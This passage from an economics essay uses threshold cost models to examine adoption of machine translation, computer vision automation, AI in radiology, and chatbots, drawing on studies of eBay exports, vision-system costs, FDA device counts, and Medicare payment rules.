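The best measurement of such a use comes from eBay. At 10 cents a word, translating a 12-word listing title into one language would cost $1.20, too much for a cheap item that may not sell. In 2014 eBay introduced its own system, which translated Spanish searches into English and the titles of the results into Spanish within milliseconds. *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2018) compared US exports on eBay to Spanish-speaking Latin America with those to countries that did not get the system.

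The first estimate of the increase in exports was 17.5%, but the published version of the study puts it at 10.9%. The increase was larger for cheap products, long titles, inexperienced buyers and goods that vary a lot from one seller to another, as one would expect if language had made searching difficult. Results were similar when the economists used American exports outside eBay to the same countries as the comparison, which makes it less likely that eBay's sales had moved from one country to another.

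The experiment tests the effect of quality, though, not price. eBay had previously used Microsoft's Bing Translator, so buyers went from one free translation to a better one. On the 500 most common searches, the share of translations that language experts accepted rose from 84.4% to 91.4%. If that improvement raised exports by around a tenth, the first free translations may have raised them more, but there is no comparable measurement of that.

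### Who, when, how fast and how far

A threshold model predicts well which kinds of text switched to machine translation first. At today's prices, say $100 per 1,000 words for a human translator, nothing for the machine and $50 an hour for the reader's time, machine translation for one reader saves money under ALPAC's formula even if the text takes an hour longer to read. For a company page with 10,000 readers, it saves money only if each reader loses less than a second per 1,000 words. The formula overstates the difference, since companies don't bear the full cost of their readers' time, but it correctly puts private reading and rough drafts first, then product listings, and published or legally binding text last.

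The model is much worse at predicting the date. Machine translation was free in 1997, so a forecast from price alone would have predicted that professional work would disappear around then, but the number of American translators kept growing until about 2021. A forecast based on when machines would match people would have been too late. *The Disruptions of Neural Machine Translation* cites a widely repeated 2017 estimate, by the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, that machines would outperform human translators by 2024. That now looks roughly right for ordinary text between major languages. But translators' relative pay had begun to fall around 2010, and their numbers around 2021. Customers had been willing to buy an inferior translation, or a corrected one, at a lower price.

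A forecaster also could not have predicted the speed of change from the price, which could not fall any further. The speed depended on how quickly quality improved and how much customers differed in the quality they required, and nobody had measured those differences. Agencies also made adoption uneven. When a large subtitling agency switches to post-editing, every translator who works for it faces the new rate at once, whatever their own threshold. But an agency that has adopted machine translation may still use it for only part of its work. At TranslateMedia, post-editing accounted for 26% of the words in Terribile's records.

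If adoption had stopped at post-editing, at 60% of the old price, translators would have kept plenty of work, as they did for about a decade. But customers can also drop the human check, which leaves translators with no part in the text. The machine's price doesn't have to fall any further for this to happen. Customers only have to decide that the remaining errors cost them less than a reviewer. Court documents that require an expert's signature will stay with translators until the rules change, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than the person who signs.

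## Computer vision

Computer vision software interprets photographs, video and scans, for example to find faulty products on an assembly line or suspicious objects in X-rayed luggage. Visual work differs more from one workplace to the next than translation does. A bakery that wants to spot spoiled ingredients with a camera needs software that recognises its own ingredients under its own lights. Someone has to adapt the software to each use, and its price does not include that cost.

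In January 2024, *Beyond AI Exposure*, by Svanberg, Li and colleagues, forecast automation from the cost of computer vision systems. For each task and firm, it compared the cost of a system as accurate as the workers with the cost of the workers. Earlier studies had mostly estimated exposure, the share of work that AI could technically do at any cost, which doesn't predict when automation will happen. The paper uses a threshold model in which a firm's gain is what it pays people to do the task. Svanberg and colleagues estimated those gains from official data on wages and firm sizes, not from an adoption curve, and one of the dates they gave was 2026.

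### Tasks and required accuracy

The list of tasks came from O\*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor describes 1,016 occupations and about 19,000 tasks. The researchers picked 190 work activities that might involve vision, such as inspecting items for damage, and reviewed the 1,922 task descriptions linked to them. They identified 420 vision tasks, 414 of which occur in American businesses outside farming. They left out driving, which needs much more than vision, and work whose standard changes every time, such as checking how the costumes for a new play look under stage lights.

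The researchers set the quality threshold for each task by surveying people who knew the job. Respondents gave the highest error rate a worker could have and still count as qualified, and each task received about nine answers on average. For 33 tasks the researchers found nobody familiar with the work, so they used the average for the other tasks, 92% accuracy. The answers are rough because people seldom think of their own mistakes as a percentage. But they are a direct measure of what users require, which a forecaster of office dictation in 1997 did not have.

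The researchers assumed that no firm would replace its workers with a less accurate system. But many translation customers accepted worse work at a lower price, so adoption could be faster than the researchers forecast.

### The cost of a custom system

In the model, a firm starts with an existing vision model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on labelled pictures of the firm's own work. The system lasts five years and costs

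C = E + D + T + Σ [ (M + D) / 1.05^t + (R + T) / (1.05 × 1.22)^t ], for t = 0 to 4

E is the cost of building the system, M is yearly maintenance, D is labelled data, T is the computing for training and R is the computing to run the system. Data and training appear twice because the system needs retraining each year as conditions change. The formula discounts future costs by 5% a year, and computing gets cheaper every year.

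The engineering costs come from a single case study of a demand-forecasting system. The system did not involve images, but the researchers applied its costs to every vision task. Building it took six months and cost $1.765m, about four fifths of which paid for six IBM engineers at $40,000 a month each. Maintenance cost $242,840 a year. Over five years, engineering comes to $2.87m in today's money.

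The cost of data depends on the accuracy the task requires. In the researchers' formula, the error rate falls with the 0.12 power of the number of labelled examples, so halving the error rate takes about 320 times as many examples. A firm that could afford the pictures for 92% accuracy might therefore be far from able to afford them for 96%. A labelled picture costs nothing where cameras already record the work and its outcome, and up to about $21 where it takes special equipment or an expert's time. The experiments behind the formula did not go above 95% accuracy, and about 40% of the tasks needed more, so the costs for those tasks are extrapolations.

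Computing costs little by comparison. According to the study's figures, training on a million pictures costs about $1.20, and running the system costs at most $800 a year for each full-time worker it replaces.

### Minimum viable scale

The minimum viable scale is the volume of work above which a system costs less than human labour. Like the reaper's threshold acreage, it exists because most of the cost is fixed, while the wages saved grow with the volume of work.

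Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of ingredients. Automating this task would save about $14,400 a year, or $2,880 per baker. Engineering a computer vision system to do it would cost the equivalent of $631,000 a year, so the system would break even only at a firm with at least 219 bakers, even if data and computing were free.

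A bare-bones version reduces the minimum to about 55 bakers. It assumes free data, free computing and two part-time engineers who cost $165,000 for the initial work and about $120,000 a year afterwards.

Across the economy, 36% of jobs include at least one vision task, but only 8% include one that was worth automating. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay in American businesses outside farming. Firms would have gained by automating the tasks behind 23% of that pay, or 0.4% of all pay. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

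| Assumption | Share of pay for vision tasks worth automating |
|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own system | 23% |
| The same, but a system is worth twice as much as the labour it replaces | 30% |
| The same, but engineering costs a fifth as much | At most 33% |
| Bare-bones system in each firm | 49% |
| One system for each task, shared by the whole economy | 88% |

Labelled data is a large part of the obstacle to automation. The bare-bones version has slightly higher engineering costs than the version at a fifth of the full engineering cost, yet it makes much more automation worthwhile. Since computing costs so little, nearly all of the difference must come from the free data.

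Sharing has the largest effect because it spreads the fixed cost over many firms, as it did for farmers who bought a reaper together. One company could develop a system and sell it as a service to everyone with the same need, like the diamond-grading tool that Svanberg and colleagues mention. They found that serving one industry group would provide most of the necessary scale, but they doubted that shared services would spread quickly. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumours in ultrasound images, firms may refuse to share their pictures, and selling to thousands of separate companies is slow and expensive.

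### The forecast to 2042

The study's dates depend on how fast costs fall. If the cost of a system halved every year from 2022, half of vision work would be worth automating for individual firms by 2026. If it fell by 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042. At 20% a year, the researchers expected the process to take decades.

An exponential fall in cost produces only roughly linear gains in automation because the value of a task varies so much between firms. The most that a system could cost and still be justified ranges from under $1,000 for some tasks to over $100m for others, a span of about 17 halvings. Each halving adds only the tasks worth between the new cost and the old one. If pay were spread evenly over the whole range on a logarithmic scale, each halving would add about six percentage points. In the table above, doubling a system's value, which has the same effect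 as halving its cost, raised the share by a similar amount, from 23% to 30%.

Those two percentages are enough to fit the threshold formula used for the invoice program. The fit gives a spread of gains, σ, of about 3.2, compared with 1.5 for the invoice firms. It also implies that the cost has to fall about elevenfold before half of the work is worth automating. The fitted formula roughly reproduces the published dates.

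| Yearly fall in system cost | Half of vision pay worth automating, by the fitted formula | Published forecast | Bakers needed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2025 | By 2026 | 14 |
| 20% | 2033 | "Decades" for vision tasks | 90 |
| 10% | 2045 | After 2042 | 144 |

The last column shows the minimum viable scale of the ingredient checker, counting only engineering costs. After four years of halving costs, the five-person bakery would still do better to check its flour by eye.

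Svanberg and colleagues also simulated shared services whose reach grew by 5%, 10% or 20% a year. They expected significant automation within a decade at 20% growth, but at 5% it would take several decades to reach its full potential. They concluded that job losses would be gradual. Even if costs halved every year and firms automated as soon as doing so saved money, workers would lose 6–8% of the pay for vision tasks a year at the peak, while American private employers ordinarily cut about 11% of jobs every year.

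### Costs and adoption since the forecast

Reaching half by 2026 required costs to halve four times. That would have cut the five-year engineering bill from $2.87m to about $180,000, a quarter of what even the bare-bones system costs. Cheaper computing could not achieve this, because computing was never a large part of the bill.

The cost of labelling has hardly moved either. Al-Hamadani (2025), in *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?*, reports that commercial services have charged 10 to 50 cents to mark one object in a picture for about a decade. He budgets $11,616 for a detector that recognises 100 kinds of object, with $10,800 for labelling, $316 for training and $500 for a device to run it on. The budget includes only $300 of engineers' time and leaves out installing cameras, connecting them to the production line and keeping everything running. That kind of work accounts for most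 of the gap between $11,616 and $2.87m. A forecaster who looked only at the cost of the model would predict automation in almost every workshop, since even the bakery would recover $11,616 within a year.

There is little direct evidence of how the cost of this work has changed. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, returned to the same 420 tasks in March 2026 with newer wage data, but took their engineering, data and computing costs from the 2024 study, so their results can't show whether a custom system has become cheaper. The cost of such a system seems unlikely to have halved every year, since most of it was salaries and labelling.

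Evidence on adoption is also limited. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by some of the same researchers, cites a survey in which fewer than 6% of American firms used AI-related technologies, but those firms had 18% of all employees. This fits the prediction that large firms adopt first. But the survey predates the forecast and covers all kinds of AI, so it cannot show whether the predicted dates are right.

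Svanberg and colleagues compared their estimates with the risk of unemployment in different occupations from 2010 to 2020. The estimates explained 10.9% of the variation. Most earlier measures of exposure explained less than 3%, although one explained 10.7%. Unemployment has many causes, and the test used exposure and cost-effectiveness together, so it gives little evidence of whether adding costs improved the prediction.

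### General models that read images

The forecast could also fail if firms no longer need custom systems. General models such as GPT and Gemini accept a picture and a question in ordinary language, without any labelled examples. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that general models would remove the need for custom systems, for two reasons. First, developers of general models would lack the necessary pictures, because many workplaces have no cameras or keep their images private. For example, one manufacturer wanted to identify its spare parts from customers' photos of broken ones, and no outside developer was likely to have labelled pictures of them all. Second, the researchers expected progress in general models to slow, because each small improvement required far more computing than the last.

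Al-Hamadani's experiment supports the first reason. On everyday objects, a custom-trained detector was 91.2% accurate, against 68.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 71.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4. The custom detector could not recognise any products outside its training, whereas the general models recognised just over half. But the general models did much better on consumer electronics (75–85%) than on rare equipment such as geological survey instruments (25–40%), which appear in few pictures online. The test of rare equipment used only 100 images, and both general models are now old.

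At 2024 prices, Gemini cost $0.00025 per image, and Al-Hamadani calculated that a custom detector for 100 kinds of object would be cheaper only after about 55 million images. This comparison ignores the cost of correcting errors. Gemini made about 23 more errors per 100 images than the custom detector. If a person paid $30 an hour needs 12 seconds to correct each one, the extra errors cost 2.3 cents per image, almost a hundred times Gemini's price. Including them lowers the break-even point to about half a million images. A lower price for Gemini would barely change that figure, but fewer errors would raise it.

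General models have since made far fewer errors, contrary to the second reason for doubt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The study collected six answers to each question and calculated the chance that a model would answer all four variants correctly four times in a row.

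| Model | Right on a single try, all questions | Right on all 16 tries, vision | Right on all 16 tries, mathematics and rule-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 90.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 73.9% | 92.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 62.4% | 83.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 30.5% | 70.8% |

Between these versions, both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models improved more on vision than on mathematics and rule-following, but vision remained a weak point. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included an image. The most common were misjudging a position or direction (31%) and miscounting (23%), and many answers were off by one. Longer reasoning barely helped with vision. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high effort instead of low, its score for 16 correct tries rose from 55% to 98% in mathematics and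 rule-following, but only from 67% to 70% in vision.

These figures understate how well the models would do on ordinary pictures, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. A single person answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did on one try. The results still matter for inspection work, where a system answers nearly the same question thousands of times. About half of the shortfall in reliability came from questions that a model got wrong every time. A firm could correct occasional errors by asking several times and taking the most common answer, but this would not help if the model miscounts the same tray of parts on every attempt.

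Results on other tests are less favourable. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used 2,876 questions that three people had each answered correctly. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, got 65.6% right at least once in three tries, and no model exceeded 27.5% on counting. The researchers had removed questions that models found easy, and they did not test GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), errors of perception accounted for 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models, and errors of reasoning for 5%. Another 41% came from failing to infer something the picture did not show, such as an object hidden behind an obstacle.

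Factory inspection is harder for vision-language models than answering questions about everyday objects. *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026) explains that most of these models shrink pictures before analysing them, which can erase small defects. A scratch six pixels wide in a 640-pixel image is only about three pixels wide at 336. The models have also never seen the particular defects that matter at one site, and they can write fluent reports with the wrong maintenance codes. In *GenAU*, Zhou, Rehm and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to detect, locate and describe defects in many products. On two test sets it was better than comparable methods at deciding whether a picture showed a defect, but worse than specialised systems at marking exactly where the defect was.

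Developers have therefore reduced the need for customisation but not eliminated it. The review *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes general models as promising where a new product reaches the factory before there are enough pictures to train a custom system, but concludes that they have not solved the problem of locating defects precisely. According to *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026), the main ways manufacturers use general models still involve adapting them, with carefully written instructions or further training.

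Where a general model is accurate enough, a firm saves the cost of labelled data and training but still has to install and maintain the system. The bare-bones scenario matches this situation, so 49% is a better estimate than 23% for such tasks. The 49% figure would be too optimistic for all vision work in 2026, because many tasks involve unusual objects or need more reliability than general models provide. But if a vendor can sell the installed system to a whole industry, the share could be much higher than 49%.

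None of this makes the system worthwhile for the bakery, which would gain only if the system cost less than $14,400 a year, about an eleventh of the bare-bones cost. A baker could photograph the flour with a phone and have a general model check it for a fraction of a cent, but checking it by eye is quicker.

### Partial automation

The 2024 study treated automation as all or nothing. Li and colleagues allow for partial automation, in which AI does part of a task and a person does the rest. In their model, each firm chooses the accuracy that minimises its total cost, which can mean no, partial or full automation.

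In the model, a task has a visual part, which makes up a share δ of the work, and a remainder that only people can do. If people do the whole task for a cost of W, the firm's cost with AI is

W × [ δ(1 − r) + (1 − δ) ] + κ

Here r is the share of the visual work that AI saves, and κ is the cost of the AI system. Both increase with accuracy, but κ increases faster and faster.

In an invented example, a parcel company pays people $1m a year to read damaged labels, and the work is entirely visual. A system that saves 80% of their time costs $300,000 a year, and a better one that saves 91% costs $450,000. Including the remaining labor, the company would spend $500,000 a year with the cheaper system and $540,000 with the better one. It therefore chooses the cheaper system and keeps people for the last fifth of the work, even though it could automate more.

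Li and colleagues fine-tuned a vision model in 80 configurations to estimate how quickly the gains from larger systems shrink. For a task with two categories, such as faulty or sound, a small system saved 80% of the visual work. Using four times as many images and a hundred times as much training computation raised this only to 91%. For a task with 500 categories, the same increase raised the saving from 35% to 75%, so harder tasks need a much larger system before the gains level off.

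The researchers used entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to convert accuracy into labour saved. If AI narrows ten equally likely categories to two, it removes 70% of the uncertainty, and they assume that it saves about 70% of the work. They justify this with psychological experiments in which people took longer to choose when there was more uncertainty. But a person choosing between the last two categories still has to look at the picture, which takes time even when the AI has done most of the work, as in post-editing a translation. The model therefore probably overstates the benefit of partial automation.

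At the firm level, 10.8% of pay for the visual part of these tasks was worth automating. Partial automation accounted for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, mostly because they are small.

The total is less than half of the 23% in the earlier study, even though partial automation gives firms an extra option. One likely reason is that Svanberg and colleagues asked for the worst error rate an employer would tolerate, whereas Li and colleagues asked for the typical error rate of people doing the job, which is presumably lower. The last gains in accuracy cost the most, so a slightly stricter standard can rule out many tasks. An earlier version of the model, in Svanberg's *The Economic Advantage of Computer Vision Over Human Labor* (2023), found that computer vision had an advantage only in the very largest firms. As with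 the reaper, the estimated threshold depends heavily on inputs that reasonable researchers can disagree about.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest option in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their results support this only where each firm pays for its own system. With enough users sharing a system, even the expensive last gains in accuracy are worth paying for. If firms in an industry group shared one, 96.7% of the visual work would be worth automating. If the whole economy shared one, 99.6% would be worth automating, and 95.8% would be worth automating fully.

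Shared systems suit some jobs better than others. Airport security screeners look for similar objects at every airport, and their vision tasks have few categories. In the model, sharing systems across the industry would automate about 24% of screeners' working time, almost all of it fully. Zoologists spend 13% of their time on two vision tasks that require distinguishing more than 250 kinds of animals or plants. Less than half of that time would be automated in the model, all of it partially.

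## Medical image reading

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. Their work seems well suited to computer vision because their time is expensive and their images are already digital. One product can also serve thousands of hospitals that look for the same diseases, so the fixed costs that ruled out automation for a small bakery matter much less.

AI also became capable of some tasks early. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives the example of CheXNet, a free model from 2017 that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. It takes less than a second per scan on an ordinary graphics card. A forecaster who looked only at price and benchmark scores would have concluded that AI crossed the price and quality thresholds for detecting pneumonia in 2017.

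### The 2016 forecast

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, had made a much broader forecast the year before. He told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten, according to a trainee radiologist's essay in The New Republic.

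Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction about AI from his advice about training radiologists. The advice depended on AI's accuracy, but also on hospitals letting software replace radiologists, reading scans being most of the job, and doctors not ordering many more scans once reading them became cheap.

Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more radiologists, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% from the year before. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 positions, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Mousa's slightly older pay figure of $520,000 was already 48% above the 2015 average, although consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period. Hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025.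 The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, a heavy user of AI, has 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

As with translators, growing employment does not prove that the technology had no effect, because demand for scans rose for other reasons, including an ageing population. Faster reading can also create demand. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. Results came back in about half the time, and the number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

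Hinton has since said that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and was right about the direction but wrong about the timing, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. The forecast may have made radiologists scarcer, since the trainee in The New Republic knew people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

### Many products, light use

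The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,524 AI-enabled medical devices by the end of March 2026. By RT Medical's count, 1,164 of them were for radiology. The FDA's list reached 1,614 devices in September, according to IntuitionLabs, so the number for radiology is probably now about 1,200. The FDA warns that the list is incomplete.

The best figures on hospital use come from the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, which reports a survey of every radiology department in Britain. In 2025, 75% of departments used AI, up from 69% in 2024, and 58% used it to point out features on scans. Mousa cites an estimate that 48% of radiologists in the United States used AI at all in 2024. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that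 81% of American hospitals used AI in 2025, but that figure includes administrative tools.

Radiologists can adopt AI tools widely and still use them on relatively few scans. In a network of 20 centres described by Antonopoulos, 91% of radiologists had used AI tools, but the tools processed nearly 400,000 scans between January 2021 and June 2025, or about 12 a day at each centre. By comparison, one emergency radiologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez of reading 150 to 200 scans in a single night shift. The average of 12 probably understates current use, since the centres are unlikely to have introduced all the tools at once.

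Use is light partly because most products look for a single finding in one type of scan. Tools for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60% of the models, but these diseases account for a minority of American scans. A radiologist would need dozens of tools to cover an ordinary day's work.

### Conditions as terms in the model

A hospital that buys an AI tool also has to satisfy regulators, insurers and its own radiologists. The threshold model can include these requirements. Suppose a department reads n scans of one kind a year and its radiologists cost w dollars a minute. It gains from a tool that assists them when

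n × [ w(s − v) + p ] > C + I

Here s is the reading time the tool saves on each scan, in minutes, v is the time spent checking its output, and p is any extra payment from the patient's insurer. C is the yearly licence fee, and I is the yearly cost of installing, testing and monitoring the tool. If the software reads scans alone, the condition becomes

A × n × [ wT − (1 − P)f − L ] > C + I

T is the time a radiologist would have taken, f is the fee for the reading, and L is the expected cost of compensation for errors. A is 1 if the regulator allows the software to read alone and 0 if not. P is 1 if insurers still pay the fee when no radiologist reads the image and 0 if not.

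In an invented example, a department reads 20,000 mammograms (breast X-rays) a year. Radiologists spend two minutes on each, and their time costs $5 a minute, about what the average American radiologist's salary implies. An assistive tool saves one minute per scan, but its output takes half a minute to check. The licence costs $30,000 a year, and so do installation and monitoring. The fee is $10, and one scan in 100,000 leads to a $500,000 claim.

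| Arrangement | Yearly gain | Yearly cost | Worth adopting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive tool, no extra payment | $50,000 | $60,000 | No |
| Assistive tool, $7 extra per scan | $190,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| Software alone, insurers pay the usual fee | $100,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| Software alone, insurers pay nothing | −$100,000 | $60,000 | No |

The $7 payment in the example is real. In 2001 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying that much extra for each screening mammogram that a radiologist read with computer-aided detection, early software that marked suspicious areas. By 2010, clinicians read about 74% of American mammograms with it. But in a study of 43 clinics, the seven that had adopted the software ordered 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018. In the example, $7 a scan would justify buying a tool that slowed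 radiologists down by half a minute. A forecaster who included the payment would have been right about adoption, even though the software did not help patients.

Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so a department gets no fee when software reads the scan alone. A department that covers its costs earns at least as much from each reading as the radiologist's time costs. It would therefore lose money by giving up the fee to automate, even if the software were perfect and free. This doesn't apply to a health service with a fixed budget, which isn't paid per scan.

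Clearance adds only a modest cost for assistive tools. Makers have to show that a tool performs as well as one already on the market, and they can spread the expense over all their customers. In July 2025, 96% of the AI devices on the FDA's list had been cleared this way, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. Makers of autonomous software must also show that it rejects images that are blurred or that it cannot read reliably. Retrained models need new approval, so the tools hospitals can buy lag behind those developers can build.

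Liability can add to the cost of using AI or prevent its adoption altogether. In the example, the department would face one $500,000 claim every five years on average, which an insurer could cover for a premium of about $5 a scan. But Mousa finds that American malpractice policies now often exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. A hospital without cover risks having to pay the whole claim itself. The software's maker can remove this obstacle by taking on the risk. Digital Diagnostics, for example, compensates clinics for errors made by IDx-DR, its program for detecting diabetic eye disease, provided the clinics followed the label.

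How well a tool fits with the rest of the work affects v and I. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a single chest scan for which one tool puts its findings in the image archive, another adds a score to its own worklist and a third requires a separate login. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because they have to sort true alerts from false ones. Hospitals also have to test tools locally, since accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on another hospital's scans.

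AI tools that take over a slow manual step do better. One saves a Mayo Clinic radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney scan, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). In British cancer centres, software outlines tumours and organs for radiotherapy, and an oncologist checks the result. About this software, 76% of the centres that use it say it reduces their workload. But in radiology, the Royal College of Radiologists concludes that AI is not yet reducing workloads overall.

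Radiologists spend only part of their time reading images, which also limits the gain. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time on it. Software that halved that time would free 18% of their day. The share is presumably higher for radiologists who now read scans remotely.

### A heart-valve procedure

The adoption of a new heart operation in the United States shows how much accounting for payment rules can improve a threshold forecast. *Paying for Progress* (El Amrani and Evdokimova, 2026) studied TAVR, which replaces a heart valve through a thin tube instead of by open-heart surgery. Medicare began covering TAVR in 2012, but for the first three years it paid about the same as for surgery, although TAVR cost hospitals more. The paper estimates that a hospital earned $3,200 less on a TAVR case than on a surgical one in 2014, and $4,000 to $7,000 more from 2015,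 when Medicare raised the rate.

There were 66 new adopters in 2014, 63 in 2015 and 68 in 2016, and 43% of the hospitals that chose to adopt by 2019 did so before the payment rate rose. A threshold model based on payment would instead predict few adopters before 2015 and then a jump.

El Amrani and Evdokimova attribute this to competition for patients. They used Medicare records to estimate how much farther patients would travel to reach a hospital that offered TAVR. Even patients with about a 7% chance of receiving the procedure would travel an extra 6 to 20 minutes. In 2012, offering TAVR raised a hospital's number of valve patients from 42 to 63 a year, and 15 of the extra 21 were likely to have ordinary surgery. These additional patients provided about nine tenths of the value of adopting. Without them, their model predicts half as many adopters before 2015.

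The model also estimates the one-time cost of adoption, with a median of $6.5m for hospitals that adopted and $11.0m for those that never did. It predicts 521.0 adopters by 2019, and the actual number was 521. Its yearly predictions are within three hospitals of the actual number from 2014 to 2016, but five too low in 2017 and nine too high in 2018.

The higher rate affected how much hospitals used TAVR more than whether they adopted it. Hospitals that already offered TAVR performed about 10% more of these procedures when the rate rose. In the model, raising the rate two years earlier would have cost $95m and added only 0.9 hospitals.

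### Better forecast or better fit?

Adding payment and other conditions makes the threshold model more flexible, and a flexible enough model can explain any outcome. Someone using it could assume a hidden benefit when hospitals adopt something that loses money and a hidden drawback when they refuse something profitable.

The heart-valve model is partly open to this objection. El Amrani and Evdokimova took payments from Medicare records and the value of extra patients from patients' travel, not from adoption dates. But they inferred the cost of adoption from those dates, so their estimate is net of benefits they did not measure, such as income from privately insured patients. The estimated cost was negative for 11% of adopters. They also let the cost vary by year, with a jump of $2.7m after 2012, and call these yearly terms a nuisance that reflects whatever else made 2012 attractive. The near-perfect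 match for the total is therefore weak evidence.

Other results are harder to explain by the model's flexibility. Its yearly terms could shift separately in 2014 and 2016 but not in 2015, so they could not remove a jump in that year. The median cost is also close to industry estimates of about $1m for a programme plus $3m to $5m for the operating room. But El Amrani and Evdokimova fitted the model to every year up to 2019, so it has not yet predicted adoption beyond the data they had already seen.

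In 2016, a forecaster could have looked up most of the important conditions for adoption in radiology. The model would have predicted that American hospitals would buy assistive tools that saved time or brought in money, and that very few would let software read images alone. That prediction is much closer to what happened than Hinton's forecast. But the model would not have predicted when software would replace radiologists, because price trends do not show when a regulator or insurer will change a rule.

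The threshold model also doesn't fully explain the adoption of assistive tools. In a November 2025 Black Book poll of 212 imaging managers and executives, three in four saw no clear return on AI, yet adoption continued. Hospitals may buy AI to attract patients or staff, much as they offered transcatheter aortic valve replacement (TAVR), or they may expect the AI to improve. Either explanation would be consistent with the threshold model, but a forecaster would need to measure the benefit before seeing who adopts.

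### Reading without a radiologist

Software has begun to read some images alone. In the United States, IDx-DR can check photographs of the eye for diabetic damage without a doctor. It accepts only adults not already diagnosed with the condition, and refers patients to a specialist if it doesn't get two sharp images. Mousa thinks fully independent reading in American hospitals is still too rare to make a difference. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could already replace many radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, an opinion article that disagrees with him.

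In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara received a European certificate for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). The certificate covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms, and at least one radiologist must still read each mammogram that the software does not report as normal.

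Screening is a plausible place to start. European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, and Vara says about 97% are normal. A programme that screens 100,000 women a year needs 200,000 readings. If software cleared half of the mammograms on its own, the programme would need 100,000 readings, or 50,000 if only one radiologist read each remaining mammogram.

There is less evidence for the certified use than the certificate might lead readers to assume, because Vara's best-known study tested a different way of using the software. Vara (2026) says that its products serve more than half of Germany's organised screening, but Constantin found that its market-share figures differ between documents. In any case, those customers bought software that works alongside radiologists. The certificate meets only one of the conditions for adoption. Programmes that require two readings would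 also have to change their rules, and someone would have to accept liability for cancers on scans that the software had cleared.

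## Chatbots

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. It uses a language model, which is software that learned to write by processing huge amounts of text. People need only a phone or a computer to use a chatbot, while a hospital needs permission to let software read scans alone. OpenAI opened the best-known chatbot, ChatGPT, to the public in November 2022 as a free website. Competitors such as Anthropic's Claude also have free versions, and most users never pay.

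As a product's price approaches zero, the share of adopters predicted by the threshold formula approaches 100%, so everyone with anything to gain from a free chatbot should have started using it in the first week. Chatbots did spread faster than most earlier technologies, but two years later most American adults still didn't report using AI tools, because price was not the only barrier.

### Faster than the PC and the internet

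Fruits and Stout (2026) write in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 reported using AI tools by late 2024. Personal computers and the internet spread more slowly at comparable stages. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that the internet took around five years to reach the adoption level that AI reached in two. Most American homes did not have a PC until 20 years after the first mass-market model went on sale in 1981.

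The size of this lead depends on the starting dates. The two years begin with ChatGPT, but developers had been able to build products on OpenAI's GPT-3 model since November 2021. From that date, AI took three years, still less than the internet's five. The PC's starting date is just as debatable. Bayus and colleagues dated its launch to 1974, which would make the wait about 27 years.

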